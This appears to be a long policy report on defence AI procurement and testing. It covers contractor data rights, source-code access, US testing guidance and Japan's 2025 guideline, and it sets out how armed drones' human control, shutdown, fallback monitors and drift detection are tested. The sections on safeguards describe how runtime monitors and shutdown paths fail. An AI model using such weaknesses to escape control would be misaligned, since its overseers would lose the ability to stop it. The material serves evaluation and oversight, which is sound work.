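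How an official handles a doubtful marking depends on what is wrong with it. If the wording departs from the standard forms, she tells the company, which has 60 days to correct it before the government may do so at the company's expense. If the wording is standard but the claim behind it looks false, she needs reasonable grounds for a formal challenge. The company can submit a justification and can appeal the contracting officer's final decision. The government must comply with the marking until it wins the dispute.

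An appeal can take years. In June 2018, FlightSafety International delivered 21 drawings for C-5 transport aircraft training simulators. The drawings' markings included the word "proprietary", and the Air Force objected the next month. A contracting officer ruled against the company in June 2020, and the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for such disputes, agreed in November 2022. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ended the case in February 2025, nearly seven years after delivery.

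In *FlightSafety International Inc. v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that officials may challenge any marking that contradicts the government's rights in a contractor's data. FlightSafety had argued that the Air Force could dispute only who had paid for its drawings, not what the markings claimed, because the company had funded them itself and they concerned commercial products. Its lawyer accepted at the hearing that, on this view, the government could not challenge a marking that denied it any rights in a privately funded drawing. The court also held that the Air Force could use data necessary for operation or maintenance for any purpose, including later purchases, because its rights depend on the type of data, not how it is used. The parties had agreed to treat all 21 drawings as this type of data.

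Boeing had more success in 2020. It had delivered technical data with unlimited rights but added a notice telling third parties that they needed permission to use it. The Air Force rejected the notice because it was not among the standard forms. The appeals court ruled that the standard forms apply only when a company seeks to restrict the government's own rights. It sent the case back to the board for further proceedings, as the Fed Circuit Blog's *Boeing Co. v. Secretary of the Air Force* reports. The court had not decided whether Boeing's notice restricted the government's rights, so the ruling does not approve every notice of this kind. According to Crowell & Moring's *Contractors may mark unlimited rights technical data*, the board's FlightSafety decision contrasted Boeing's notice, which addressed recipients outside the US government, with FlightSafety's, which addressed everyone.

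Both rulings concern technical data rather than software, so they help a reviewer of AI only indirectly. The ministry's own specialists can still examine material they have received with a restrictive marking, but the marking makes it harder for them to consult someone outside government or hire another company to fix a fault.

### Agreements outside the standard rules

The Pentagon can avoid the standard clauses by using an "other transaction", a type of research or prototype agreement that Congress has exempted from most procurement rules. These agreements are meant to attract companies that do not normally work for the government. The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreement with OpenAI was an other transaction.

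Under an other transaction agreement, the parties negotiate rights, delivery and disclosure themselves. They can copy the standard clauses, write a better set for AI or say almost nothing on the subject. No minimum terms apply automatically, so a company could agree to build a prototype without letting officials see anything inside it. A well-informed official could also negotiate terms that fit a neural network, for example by listing the weights, the training records and the number of machines on which she may run tests.

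The ministry is in the strongest position to demand software access before it awards the prototype work, because a successful prototype can lead to a production agreement without another competition. If officials wait until the drone has performed well, the armed forces will want it quickly and the company will have less reason to make concessions.

### What auditors found in 2025

Even good contract rights are of little use if officials cannot keep track of them. In *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied five weapon programmes with known data problems: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. Similar clerical problems are likely in AI programmes, although the report is about maintenance and its five cases do not represent every programme.

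Each programme depended on single suppliers for some maintenance because it lacked data or rights. Four had an intellectual property strategy, but none of the strategies contained everything that Pentagon policy required. One Stryker contract produced at least 1,274 deliverables. The F/A-18 office had two people check 5% of each delivery and return the whole delivery if they found an error. They rejected 80% of deliveries because of improper markings. GAO warned that a programme with poor records may buy the same rights twice.

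An official told GAO that data delivered for the F-35 were often out of date, so the programme pays for access to current information in the contractor's own systems. Such access may suit AI better than a single delivery, since a company can retrain a recogniser many times in a year. But a reviewer who depends on the company's system can lose access when the agreement ends, so she should at least keep a fixed copy of the version she approved.

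The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about other contracts. The Air Force generally wrote data rights into its contracts, but its programmes did so inconsistently and staff did not have to take training in the subject. As a result, it had no reasonable assurance that it had obtained the rights it intended to, according to MeriTalk.

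### Buyers refused source code: the F-2 and the F-35

When a ministry buys from abroad, either the company or its government may refuse to hand over the software. In the late 1980s, Japan and the United States agreed to develop a Japanese fighter, later named the F-2, from the American F-16. Members of Congress objected that the project would strengthen an industrial competitor. In 1989 the American government went ahead with the project but withheld the source code of the F-16's flight-control computer, which turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft stable.

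Japanese companies wrote their own flight-control software, drawing on experience with an experimental version of the T-2 jet trainer. The F-2 first flew in 1995 and entered service in 2000. The refusal added work and risk to the project, but also gave Japan flight software that its own engineers understood and could change. When Japan planned the F-2's successor, its defence ministry wanted the freedom to modify the aircraft on its own. In 2022 Japan chose to develop the new fighter with Britain and Italy.

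The F-35's foreign partners helped pay for the aircraft's development but did not get its source code. Britain was the largest foreign contributor. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain could not buy the jet without the technology to operate it independently. Britain signed the next stage of the partnership that December after receiving assurances on this point. In November 2009, Jon Schreiber, who headed the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not give the code to any partner. American facilities would develop and distribute software upgrades instead.

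Partners can still influence what the F-35 does. British and Australian staff work at a shared laboratory in Florida on mission data files, which help the jet identify radars and other threats. They control these files but cannot read the program that processes them. A partner can therefore test how the jet responds to a particular radar, much as a black-box reviewer would, but has to trust American engineers about the code.

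A tougher contract with the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, would not have solved the problem, because the company needs the American government's permission to export the code. Japan's own contract terms would face the same limit if a Japanese drone contained an American model. The American data clause lets the Pentagon show a foreign government some limited-rights data for evaluation, if this is in the American interest. This exception does not cover detailed manufacturing data, and the definition of restricted rights in software contains no such exception.

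### Would wider access drive companies away?

Congress has considered giving the Pentagon much wider rights, mainly so that soldiers can repair their own equipment. It left major "right to repair" reforms out of its previous defence policy bill, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taking ‘More Refined’ Approach On Push For Right To Repair Reforms*. Supporters tried again with the fiscal year 2027 bill. On 4 June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee approved a version that would make government-purpose rights the default for technical data and software delivered under future contracts. A company that wanted tighter restrictions would have to list each item and show that it had paid for the development. Without this evidence, the Pentagon would automatically receive government-purpose rights, according to Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back*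 (2026).

The Senate's committee adopted its own reform, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Approves $1.14 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA With ‘Right to Repair’ Reform*. But while the two chambers were negotiating a final text, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House committee, doubted that major reforms would survive, according to the same publication's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The proposals had passed both committees but had not become law.

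Rogers had opposed the House amendment, arguing that it would "force companies to choose" between protecting their intellectual property and working with the Pentagon. He said many innovative companies would leave and the rest would charge more. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the committee, replied that the government would pay a fair price and that existing trade secret protections would stay. She also said that GAO had looked for cases of the government compromising a contractor's intellectual property and had found none.

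Some evidence supports Rogers's view. GAO reported that asking for more data or rights than a programme needs can raise costs or lead companies not to bid. In a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes, nearly half said that the price a company proposed for data, software or rights was not fair and reasonable. This could mean that companies place a high value on their designs, or that a sole supplier can charge what it likes.

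Other evidence suggests that companies will share a lot if officials ask at the right time. When the Army chose a contractor to fit a new gun system to the Stryker, it gave better ratings to bidders who offered wider data rights, and it obtained a comprehensive set of technical data. The Navy bought a full data package for the F/A-18 with its final order of aircraft. The data is divided into categories with different terms. A small number of officials can ask to see 20 sensitive specifications when they need to, which is close to supervised inspection.

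These deals weaken the claim that serious disclosure always drives companies away, but the disclosure was negotiated rather than compulsory. They also involved established defence contractors with few other customers for a fighter or an armoured vehicle. An AI company with millions of civilian users can more easily turn down a military contract, so its threat to leave is more credible. It is hard to know how often disclosure demands deter companies, because a company that never bids leaves little evidence of its reasons.

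The industry's objection is much stronger against a rule that lets the government pass a design to a competitor than against one that lets officials inspect it. For repairs, the armed forces may want another company to make a part or take over the work. A technical reviewer usually needs only to examine the system, perhaps with an independent specialist, and can therefore offer the company tighter protection in return for deeper access. The Pentagon had already moved toward matching license rights to the government's needs in a 2023 software rule. After public comments, it changed the draft's "all necessary license rights" to "license rights sufficient to meet the Government's needs", according to the text on GovInfo.

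The House amendment would make it easier to show delivered software to outside experts and would put the burden of justifying restrictions on the company. As reported, though, it applies only to what a company delivers, so officials who wanted to see the weights, training records and source code would still have to require them in the contract.

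## How human control and safeguards against malfunction are tested

An official with access to a drone's software still needs tests to show whether its operator is in control. The Pentagon has published detailed guidance on such tests, and Japan's reviewers borrow from it. The guidance grew out of five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

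### From five principles to a test manual

"Governable" was the easiest of these words to turn into a test. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behaviour, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles for Using Artificial Intelligence in War*. An engineer can check whether a system has one. "Responsible" was harder to test because it means that people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, objected that "appropriate" is open to many interpretations, The Washington Times (2020) reported. Directive 3000.09 also uses "appropriate" and has the same problem.

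The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for putting the principles into practice through policy, tools and training, according to its *Responsible AI*. In 2023 it released the Responsible AI Toolkit, which guides project teams through finding, tracking and reducing risks. The toolkit also links to software, most of it open source, including a program that attacks an image-recognition system with altered images and counts how often the attack works. The CDAO added a version of the toolkit for generative AI in December 2024.

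The CDAO (2024) also published four frameworks for planning tests. For the armed drone, the framework on models would cover how often the recogniser finds tanks in pictures. The one on systems integration would cover whether the recogniser's marks reach the ground station on time when the drone's processor is busy. The one on human systems integration would cover how operators use the marks, and the one on operations would cover whether a unit can complete a mission with the drone.

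The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is stricter because it sets requirements for the department's operational testers. They must keep a set of test images that the developer never sees and that does not overlap with the training data, so the developer cannot tune the recogniser to pass. The set must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. But the manual focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, as target recognisers usually do. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), so it does not cover many of the AI agents that armed forces now want.

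| Guidance | Force | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) | Department policy | Still in use; the public version of Directive 3000.09 incorporates them |
| Memo with six tenets (2021) and plan with 64 efforts (2022) | Instructions from leadership, but not a formal department instruction | Still the Pentagon's stated approach; 29 efforts incomplete in April |
| Responsible AI Toolkit (2023) | Voluntary | No rule to repeal; the 2024 test manual refers testers to it |
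| Four test frameworks (2024) | Advice | CDAO still listed all four in July |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Binding on the department when issued | Unclear since the January strategy |

CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* lists the frameworks. In its January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) names test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding that it wants to eliminate. A monthly board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, which probably covers most of the guidance in the table. The memo also requires commercial suppliers' newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Its paragraph on responsible AI is about ideological "tuning" and suppliers' limits on military use. The memo neither repeals nor mentions the five principles.

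The offices that apply the guidance have also been cut back or reorganised in the past two years. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that issued the test manual to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. That August, his deputy, to whom the CDAO had reported directly, moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On 18 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The council meant for Pentagon offices to discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times.

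The effect on projects is hard to measure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports 378 AI uses across the department in February. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. Still, a project with no monitoring plan will have trouble noticing when its recogniser gets worse.

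### Four trials of an operator's control

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testing has focused on the machine's performance and reliability rather than on how it works with its operators. Such testing leaves out much of human control. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, explain that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. A test therefore has to examine both whether the button works and what operators know and do when the machine is wrong.

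To check whether operators have enough time to intervene, the tester can start from the last moment at which a cancel command still works. Suppose a drone has a mode in which it launches 12 seconds after marking a vehicle unless the operator cancels, and the command takes 2 seconds to travel and take effect. The operator then has 10 seconds to look, decide and press. If operators take 7 seconds on average but one in ten takes longer than 10, a tenth of the cancellations arrive too late even though the average is within the limit. The tester should therefore report slow responses separately and repeat the trial with operators who are tired or supervising several drones. The manual's measures include response time and workload, but it defines workload as the system's, so the tester has to add a measure of the operator's workload.

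During the test, operators should try to stop the attack at every stage, from when the target is first marked until the last second before launch, and the tester should record whether the drone stopped. Operators may approve doubtful targets to save themselves trouble if they have to give a written reason only for rejections, or if a commander questions every rejection. A realistic trial therefore needs the real screen and a commander.

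The tester plants errors on the operator's screen by adding some false marks, such as a school bus labelled as a military lorry, and removing some correct ones, so that a tank appears unmarked. Both kinds of error are necessary because an operator who checks every mark carefully may never look at the rest of the picture.

How often errors appear in a test affects how many of them operators catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If a tester plants an error in every fifth picture to save time, operators will probably look much more alert than they would be after a month in which the drone was nearly always right. Airport security services address this problem by inserting images of fake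 weapons into ordinary X-ray screening, where staff don't know when to expect one. A drone unit could plant fake targets in exercises in the same way, as long as they can never lead to a real launch.

To test whether operators know the system's limits, the tester can ask them before each run to predict whether the recogniser will be right, then compare their predictions with the result. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including outside the conditions it was designed for. Madison and colleagues describe the Army's back brief, in which subordinates explain in detail to their commander how they will carry out a mission. An operator could give a similar brief on what the drone will do if its radio link drops, and an engineer who knows the code could correct any mistakes.

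In all these trials, some operators should do the same task without the AI's marks. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the AI caused the mistakes or the pictures were difficult.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

A questionnaire is much cheaper than these trials. One example is the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. The toolkit includes TOAST, and Japan's Ministry of Defense cites it as one way to check operators' understanding.

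TOAST has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four are about how well the person understands what the system should do, its limitations, its capabilities and how it carries out tasks. Five are about the system's performance: whether it helps the person achieve their goals, performs consistently, performs as it should, gives information they are comfortable relying on, and rarely surprises them. The researchers average each group separately, so the results can show when operators rate a system's performance highly but their own understanding of it low.

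TOAST measures reported trust reasonably directly, but reported trust is different from control, and the questionnaire has no question about whether an operator can stop an attack in time. An operator may sincerely agree that she understands the drone's limitations and still be wrong about them. If she has only used it in good weather, she may be "rarely surprised" because nothing surprising has happened yet. An operator who is comfortable with the drone may also check it less.

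A high TOAST score is good only if the drone works well. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on tests during development, lists "calibrated trust" among the areas that testers should cover, meaning trust that matches how well the system works. Testers could use TOAST to help measure this by giving it to two groups of operators, one using the normal recogniser and the other a deliberately worse version, without telling either group which it had. If both groups report the same trust, operators probably cannot tell a good recogniser from a bad one. Low scores also matter, because a unit that distrusts a safe and accurate system may switch it off.

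### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have long used planted-error trials. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Half had a computer that monitored the instruments and warned them of events, and half had to watch the instruments themselves. The computer failed to warn of six events. Students with the computer missed 41% of these, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the computer also often followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. The evidence is old and comes from novices, but it shows that people can fail to act when a machine raises no alert, which the West Point experiment on cadets could not detect.

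Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger study in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that leaves operators with only a little knowledge could therefore make them rely on AI too much. But the participants were members of the public with no military training in the task, and the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it does not show how a course would affect any one person.

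*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, used a more warlike task. Participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark. They had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian, and whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in more than half the cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

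In the 2026 West Point study, the strongest recent evidence on military personnel, cadets followed wrong AI advice much less often than Holbrook's participants followed their robot. Training may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the cadets could still see the picture, while Holbrook's participants had to remember something they had seen only briefly. The studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes. But an official choosing between a lecture on automation bias and a better camera feed for the operator should probably consider the camera feed first.

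She can copy the design of these experiments, using the unit's own operators, the real screen and random assignment, but none of the experiments gives an error rate that she could apply to her drone.

### Safeguards against malfunction

Even an attentive operator cannot correct an error that the screen does not show, so engineers add functions that detect when the AI is likely to be wrong and limit the consequences.

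#### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs compares each new image with the training data. In a common design, the recogniser turns an image into a list of numbers that describe its features, and the detector measures how far this list is from those of the training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the drone warns the operator or does not mark a target. Engineers test the detector by leaving some kinds of vehicle or terrain out of the training data and counting how many images of them it flags. They also count false alarms on familiar images.

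False alarms can make a good detector useless. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 10,000 images, it will catch 9 or 10 of the roughly 10 unfamiliar ones and raise about 500 false alarms. Only about 2% of its warnings will be correct, so operators will soon ignore them. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar images.

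A detector can also badly misjudge which inputs are unfamiliar. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), by Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, reports that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the training photographs. The tester should therefore try many kinds of unfamiliar input, including some that the developer did not choose.

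#### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in the data or in the model's performance after the system enters service. Snow, a scratched camera lens or new paint on enemy vehicles can cause it. A single image may look normal despite drift, so a drift detector compares a batch of recent images, or the recogniser's confidence in them, with an earlier batch. Testers can replay recordings that run from summer into winter and count how many images the detector processes before it raises an alarm.

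This works badly when the images stay the same but their meaning changes, as when the enemy starts to move troops in ordinary delivery lorries. Someone then has to compare a sample of the recogniser's answers with what the vehicles really were, which takes people and reliable reports from the field. The manual requires testers to support timely detection of drift, and programme managers to set the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding.

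#### Uncertainty scores

A recogniser can give each mark a confidence score, such as "tank, 90%". That score is calibrated if about 900 of every 1,000 marks scored 90% are correct. Testers check this by grouping marks by score and counting how many in each group are correct. The toolkit includes a program that gives each answer a confidence score and a separate score for how unusual the input is. The second score helps because a network can give a high confidence score to an input unlike any in its training data.

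A model's confidence scores can become poorly calibrated when conditions change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods and found that with every method, the scores became less reliable as test data moved further from the training data. The scores are therefore least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when an operator needs them most. A test in familiar terrain cannot show this, so the tester should check calibration separately for each kind of terrain and weather.

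#### Safe fallback

Engineers often use runtime assurance to provide a fallback when the main AI fails. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this method, in which a small, simple program monitors the main AI and overrides it when it is about to break a rule. For the armed drone, the simple program might lock the weapon whenever the aircraft is outside its permitted area or has no recent approval from the operator. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system works in a similar way, taking control from the pilot only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

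A short fallback program with fixed rules is probably the most useful safeguard for a reviewer, because engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a neural network. They test it by deliberately causing faults, such as a frozen camera, a wrong position or a recogniser that marks everything as a tank. The fallback can fail if it depends on the same broken part as the AI. A program that locks the weapon outside a permitted area is useless if an enemy can feed the drone a false position. The fallback also cannot enforce a rule that nobody knows how to program, such as "attack only military vehicles".

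A malfunctioning system may also have no safe state to fall back on. A ground robot can usually stop, but a drone that lands at once may come down on a road or where the enemy can recover its software. The manual requires testers to support a return to an earlier version or a safer mode, so someone has to decide which mode is safer when, for example, a drone is over a town.

#### Shutdown

A shutdown test should cover the whole path from the operator's control to the weapon. The tester gives the shutdown command at different moments, including while the software is restarting or busy with another task, and measures the time until the drone can no longer attack. Operators need to know exactly when shutdown stops having any effect, which is usually at launch. A laboratory test of the button alone can miss a delay in the radio, a command that the software puts at the end of a queue, or a second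 drone that takes over the target from the first.

#### A lost radio link

On 2 August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. Because of a software fault, the drone did not start its lost-link procedure, which should have flown it home. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control through another ground station.

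Testers should cut the drone's link to its operator at each stage of a mission. They should also try partial failures, which are harder for software to detect. The drone may keep sending pictures while it receives no commands, so the operator believes she is still in control. The link may return for one second in every ten, or deliver an approval late. Jamming often affects satellite navigation too, and a drone that has lost both may be unable to navigate home. The reviewer needs to see whether the drone continues or cancels an attack that the operator approved just before the link failed, since either could be wrong in some missions.

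### How much 300 clean runs prove

If testers cut a drone's link 300 times and the drone behaves correctly every time, the result supports only a modest statistical claim.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one run goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

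(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A set of 300 clean runs supports a failure rate below about 1% (3/300), but nothing lower. A drone that fails on average once in 100 runs would still complete all 300 without failing about 5% of the time. Testers need about 3,000 clean runs to support a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support one below 1 in 10,000.

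A total of 3,000 runs supports "below 1 in 1,000" only if none of them fails. With one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need about 4,700 runs in total. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the target, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. Officials should decide before the trials how they will treat a failure. If they fix the fault and simply delete the failed run, the calculation is no longer valid.

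Few ministries will fly an armed drone 3,000 times to test one function. They can run most of the tests in simulation, which is cheap and safe, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated drone. Testers still need real flights to show that the simulation behaves like the aircraft, especially its radio and sensors. Trials of operators are harder still, because 3,000 decisions by ten people mostly show how those ten behave.

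#### Repeated scenarios

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the software does nearly the same thing on every repeat, there are only about ten independent results. Ten clean results give an upper bound of about 26%, using the exact formula, which is better for so few runs than 3/*n* (30%). Testers learn more from 300 different scenarios, although repeating one is easier to organise.

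#### Changed conditions

A clean record also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose all 300 runs took place over forest, but 10% of the drone's missions will be over desert. The bound for forest is about 1%, but the trials do not rule out a failure on every desert mission. The testers can therefore claim only that the failure rate for all missions together is below about 11% (90% of 1%, plus all of the remaining 10%). The desert rate is unlikely to be that bad, but this is a judgement based on the design and not on any trial.

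Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a less obvious version of the problem, in which an image-recognition system trained on images from many climates can get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing, because its developers keep adjusting it after trials in temperate Europe. More trials in Europe would make its test record look better but might further reduce its performance in the tropics.

The calculation is even less reliable against an enemy, because a failure rate describes situations that arise by chance. An enemy will look for a paint pattern or radio signal that makes the system fail, then use it every time. The manual therefore requires tests with deliberate attacks, including deceptive inputs and poisoned training data.

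#### Updated models

When a contractor retrains the recogniser, the earlier runs tested a model that is no longer on the drone, so strictly the count of clean runs restarts at zero. If the drone received a new model every month, testers would need 3,000 clean runs each month to keep supporting the claim of "below 1 in 1,000". A rule that the newest commercial models should arrive within 30 days of release leaves little time for those runs.

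Discarding all earlier test results after a change is sometimes too cautious. If the contractor changed only the recogniser, and the lost-link program runs separately from it, the earlier lost-link trials are still good evidence. Testers can also give the old and new recognisers the same 10,000 recorded images and study every case where their outputs differ. This is quick and often finds new mistakes, but it misses errors that both versions share. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can change its behaviour even without further training, and the manual says evaluators must consider these effects.

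### Which gaps design information can fill

An official cannot tell by observing the drone whether an update changed the lost-link program. She needs the source code of both versions, or at least a reliable record of the changes and a digital fingerprint that identifies the exact software on the drone. Design information saves the most testing after an update, because it lets her keep the trials that are still valid and repeat only the rest.

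If the training data contains few desert scenes, she should move some of her 300 runs to the desert. A clean result would then be more informative, although the failure rate she can claim would be no lower. No realistic number of flights could prove that the weapon stays locked without a recent approval, but her specialists may be able to prove it from the fallback program's code, as long as the hardware works and the program's inputs are correct.

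Because testers depend on the contractor for information, the manual requires programme managers to give them access to training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers must also help managers write contracts that cover, among other things, the developer's computing environment, the training and validation data, the model's structure and trained parameters, and the training methods. The contracts should provide enough detail to check the developer's own results. But the manual, like Directive 3000.09, does not bind companies, so testers get these items only if the manager puts them in the contract or the company agrees to share them.

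## Japan's review of AI-equipped defence systems since 2025

Like American testers, Japan's defence officials depend on contractors for evidence, but since 2025 they have had a separate technical review for AI, with a list of questions about how a system was built. Defence Minister Gen Nakatani announced the guideline behind this review on 6 June 2025. According to the Ministry of Defense transcript, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025), the ministry wanted to manage the risks of AI in all its research and development and to let companies know what to expect if they took part. Nakatani expected this to bring more AI into Japanese defence equipment.

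### From the 2024 policy to the guideline

The guideline fulfils a promise in the ministry's first AI policy, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024). Nakatani's predecessor, Minoru Kihara, announced the policy in July 2024, according to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024* (2024). It names seven fields for AI, from recognising targets and controlling unmanned vehicles to office paperwork. In all seven, AI is supposed to support human judgment, and people have to stay involved. The ministry promised to write its own guideline for research and development, drawing on talks with other governments and on voluntary AI guidance for businesses that two civilian ministries had published that April.

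Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026) writes in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning* that Japanese universities and companies have long hesitated to work with defence institutions. Some object because of the pacifist constitution or a fear of militarism, and others expect strict regulations. The ministry's guideline was partly meant to reassure them. But a ministry trying to attract companies may find it harder to insist on seeing their algorithms.

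The guideline applies only to software that uses machine learning, so it doesn't cover a weapon that selects targets by rules that engineers wrote, even if it can fire automatically. An air-defence system like the Patriot of 2003, which classified aircraft by criteria that people had set, would probably not need this review. Japan would still have to check that such a weapon was lawful, but no AI specialist would have to check what its crew could see or stop.

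The guideline covers only research and development, mainly projects that build a prototype. It appears not to cover finished weapons that Japan buys abroad or models that a contractor retrains after a system enters service. The appendix to the Japanese original, *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン*, quotes a review question about the effects of retraining in service, but that question is missing from the list that reviewers use. It may be left over from an earlier draft.

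### How officials separate high-risk from low-risk systems

Officials classify a system as low-risk if the AI's output does not affect any function that can destroy something. Other projects go to a legal and policy review. The ministry cancels projects that fail the review and classifies the systems in those that pass as high-risk.

*The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), a three-page summary from Japan's Ministry of Defense, includes a drawing of ground robots that keep watch, carry supplies, move patients or destroy enemy robots. The summary does not assign these robots risk classes, but similar machines could fall into different ones. A program that plans a supply robot's route would probably be low-risk, while one that picks out enemy robots to destroy would have to go through both reviews.

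Some press accounts made the high-risk group sound much smaller than it is. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*, which drew on reports in two Japanese newspapers, described low-risk weapons as those in which human judgment is part of the attack. By that description, an "approve" button would exempt a weapon from the technical review, but the guideline still requires the review because the AI's marks influence what the weapon destroys.

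Japan's technical review therefore covers some weapons that are exempt from the Pentagon's senior review. The armed drone from earlier sections, whose operator approves each target vehicle, is semi-autonomous under the American directive, so it does not need approval from three senior officials. Japan would classify the same drone as high-risk. Japan's approach seems sensible, since people can approve a machine's bad recommendations.

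The test is harder to apply when the AI and the weapon are separate. The guideline refers to destructive functions within the system that the equipment belongs to, but does not make clear where that system ends. Suppose AI on a network of coastal cameras reports ships to a headquarters, where staff pass the positions to a missile unit. The camera software is high-risk if the ministry counts the cameras and missiles as one system, but could be low-risk if it counts them separately, even though its mistakes can lead to the same strike.

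The project office assesses a low-risk system itself at ordinary progress meetings, using the same technical requirements that reviewers apply to high-risk systems. The guideline requires neither a legal and policy review nor a technical review, which leaves specialists more time to review weapons. But "low-risk" refers mainly to the concerns raised in the debate about autonomous weapons, and a robot that carries wounded soldiers can still drive into a ditch. Wrongly classifying a high-risk system as low-risk also removes both outside checks on the project office.

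### The legal and policy review

The ministry's research project on a combat-support unmanned vessel, for example, runs from fiscal year 2024 to fiscal year 2030, and its summary does not give the vessel a risk class. Suppose that the vessel carries missiles, a recognition model marks ships in its camera and radar pictures, and an officer on shore approves each launch over a satellite link. The model's output would affect the missiles, so the project would need a legal and policy review before it starts.

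Requirement A-1 concerns the law. The reviewers study the concept for the vessel and ask five questions:

- Does it include ways to avoid superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering?
- Can the vessel distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the former?
- Does it include ways to prevent attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage?
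- Can the crew take precautions at every stage, from choosing a target to attacking it?
- Does anything else in the concept make it impossible to use the vessel lawfully?

For the vessel, the reviewers would want to know how the officer tells a warship from a fishing boat with a similar radar signature, and whether she can divert or destroy a missile after launch if a ferry appears. They judge a plan, because nothing has been built yet. The Japanese wording of A-1 is a double negative that rules out projects for which the ministry cannot ensure compliance with the law, so a concept can pass without proof that every later attack will be lawful.

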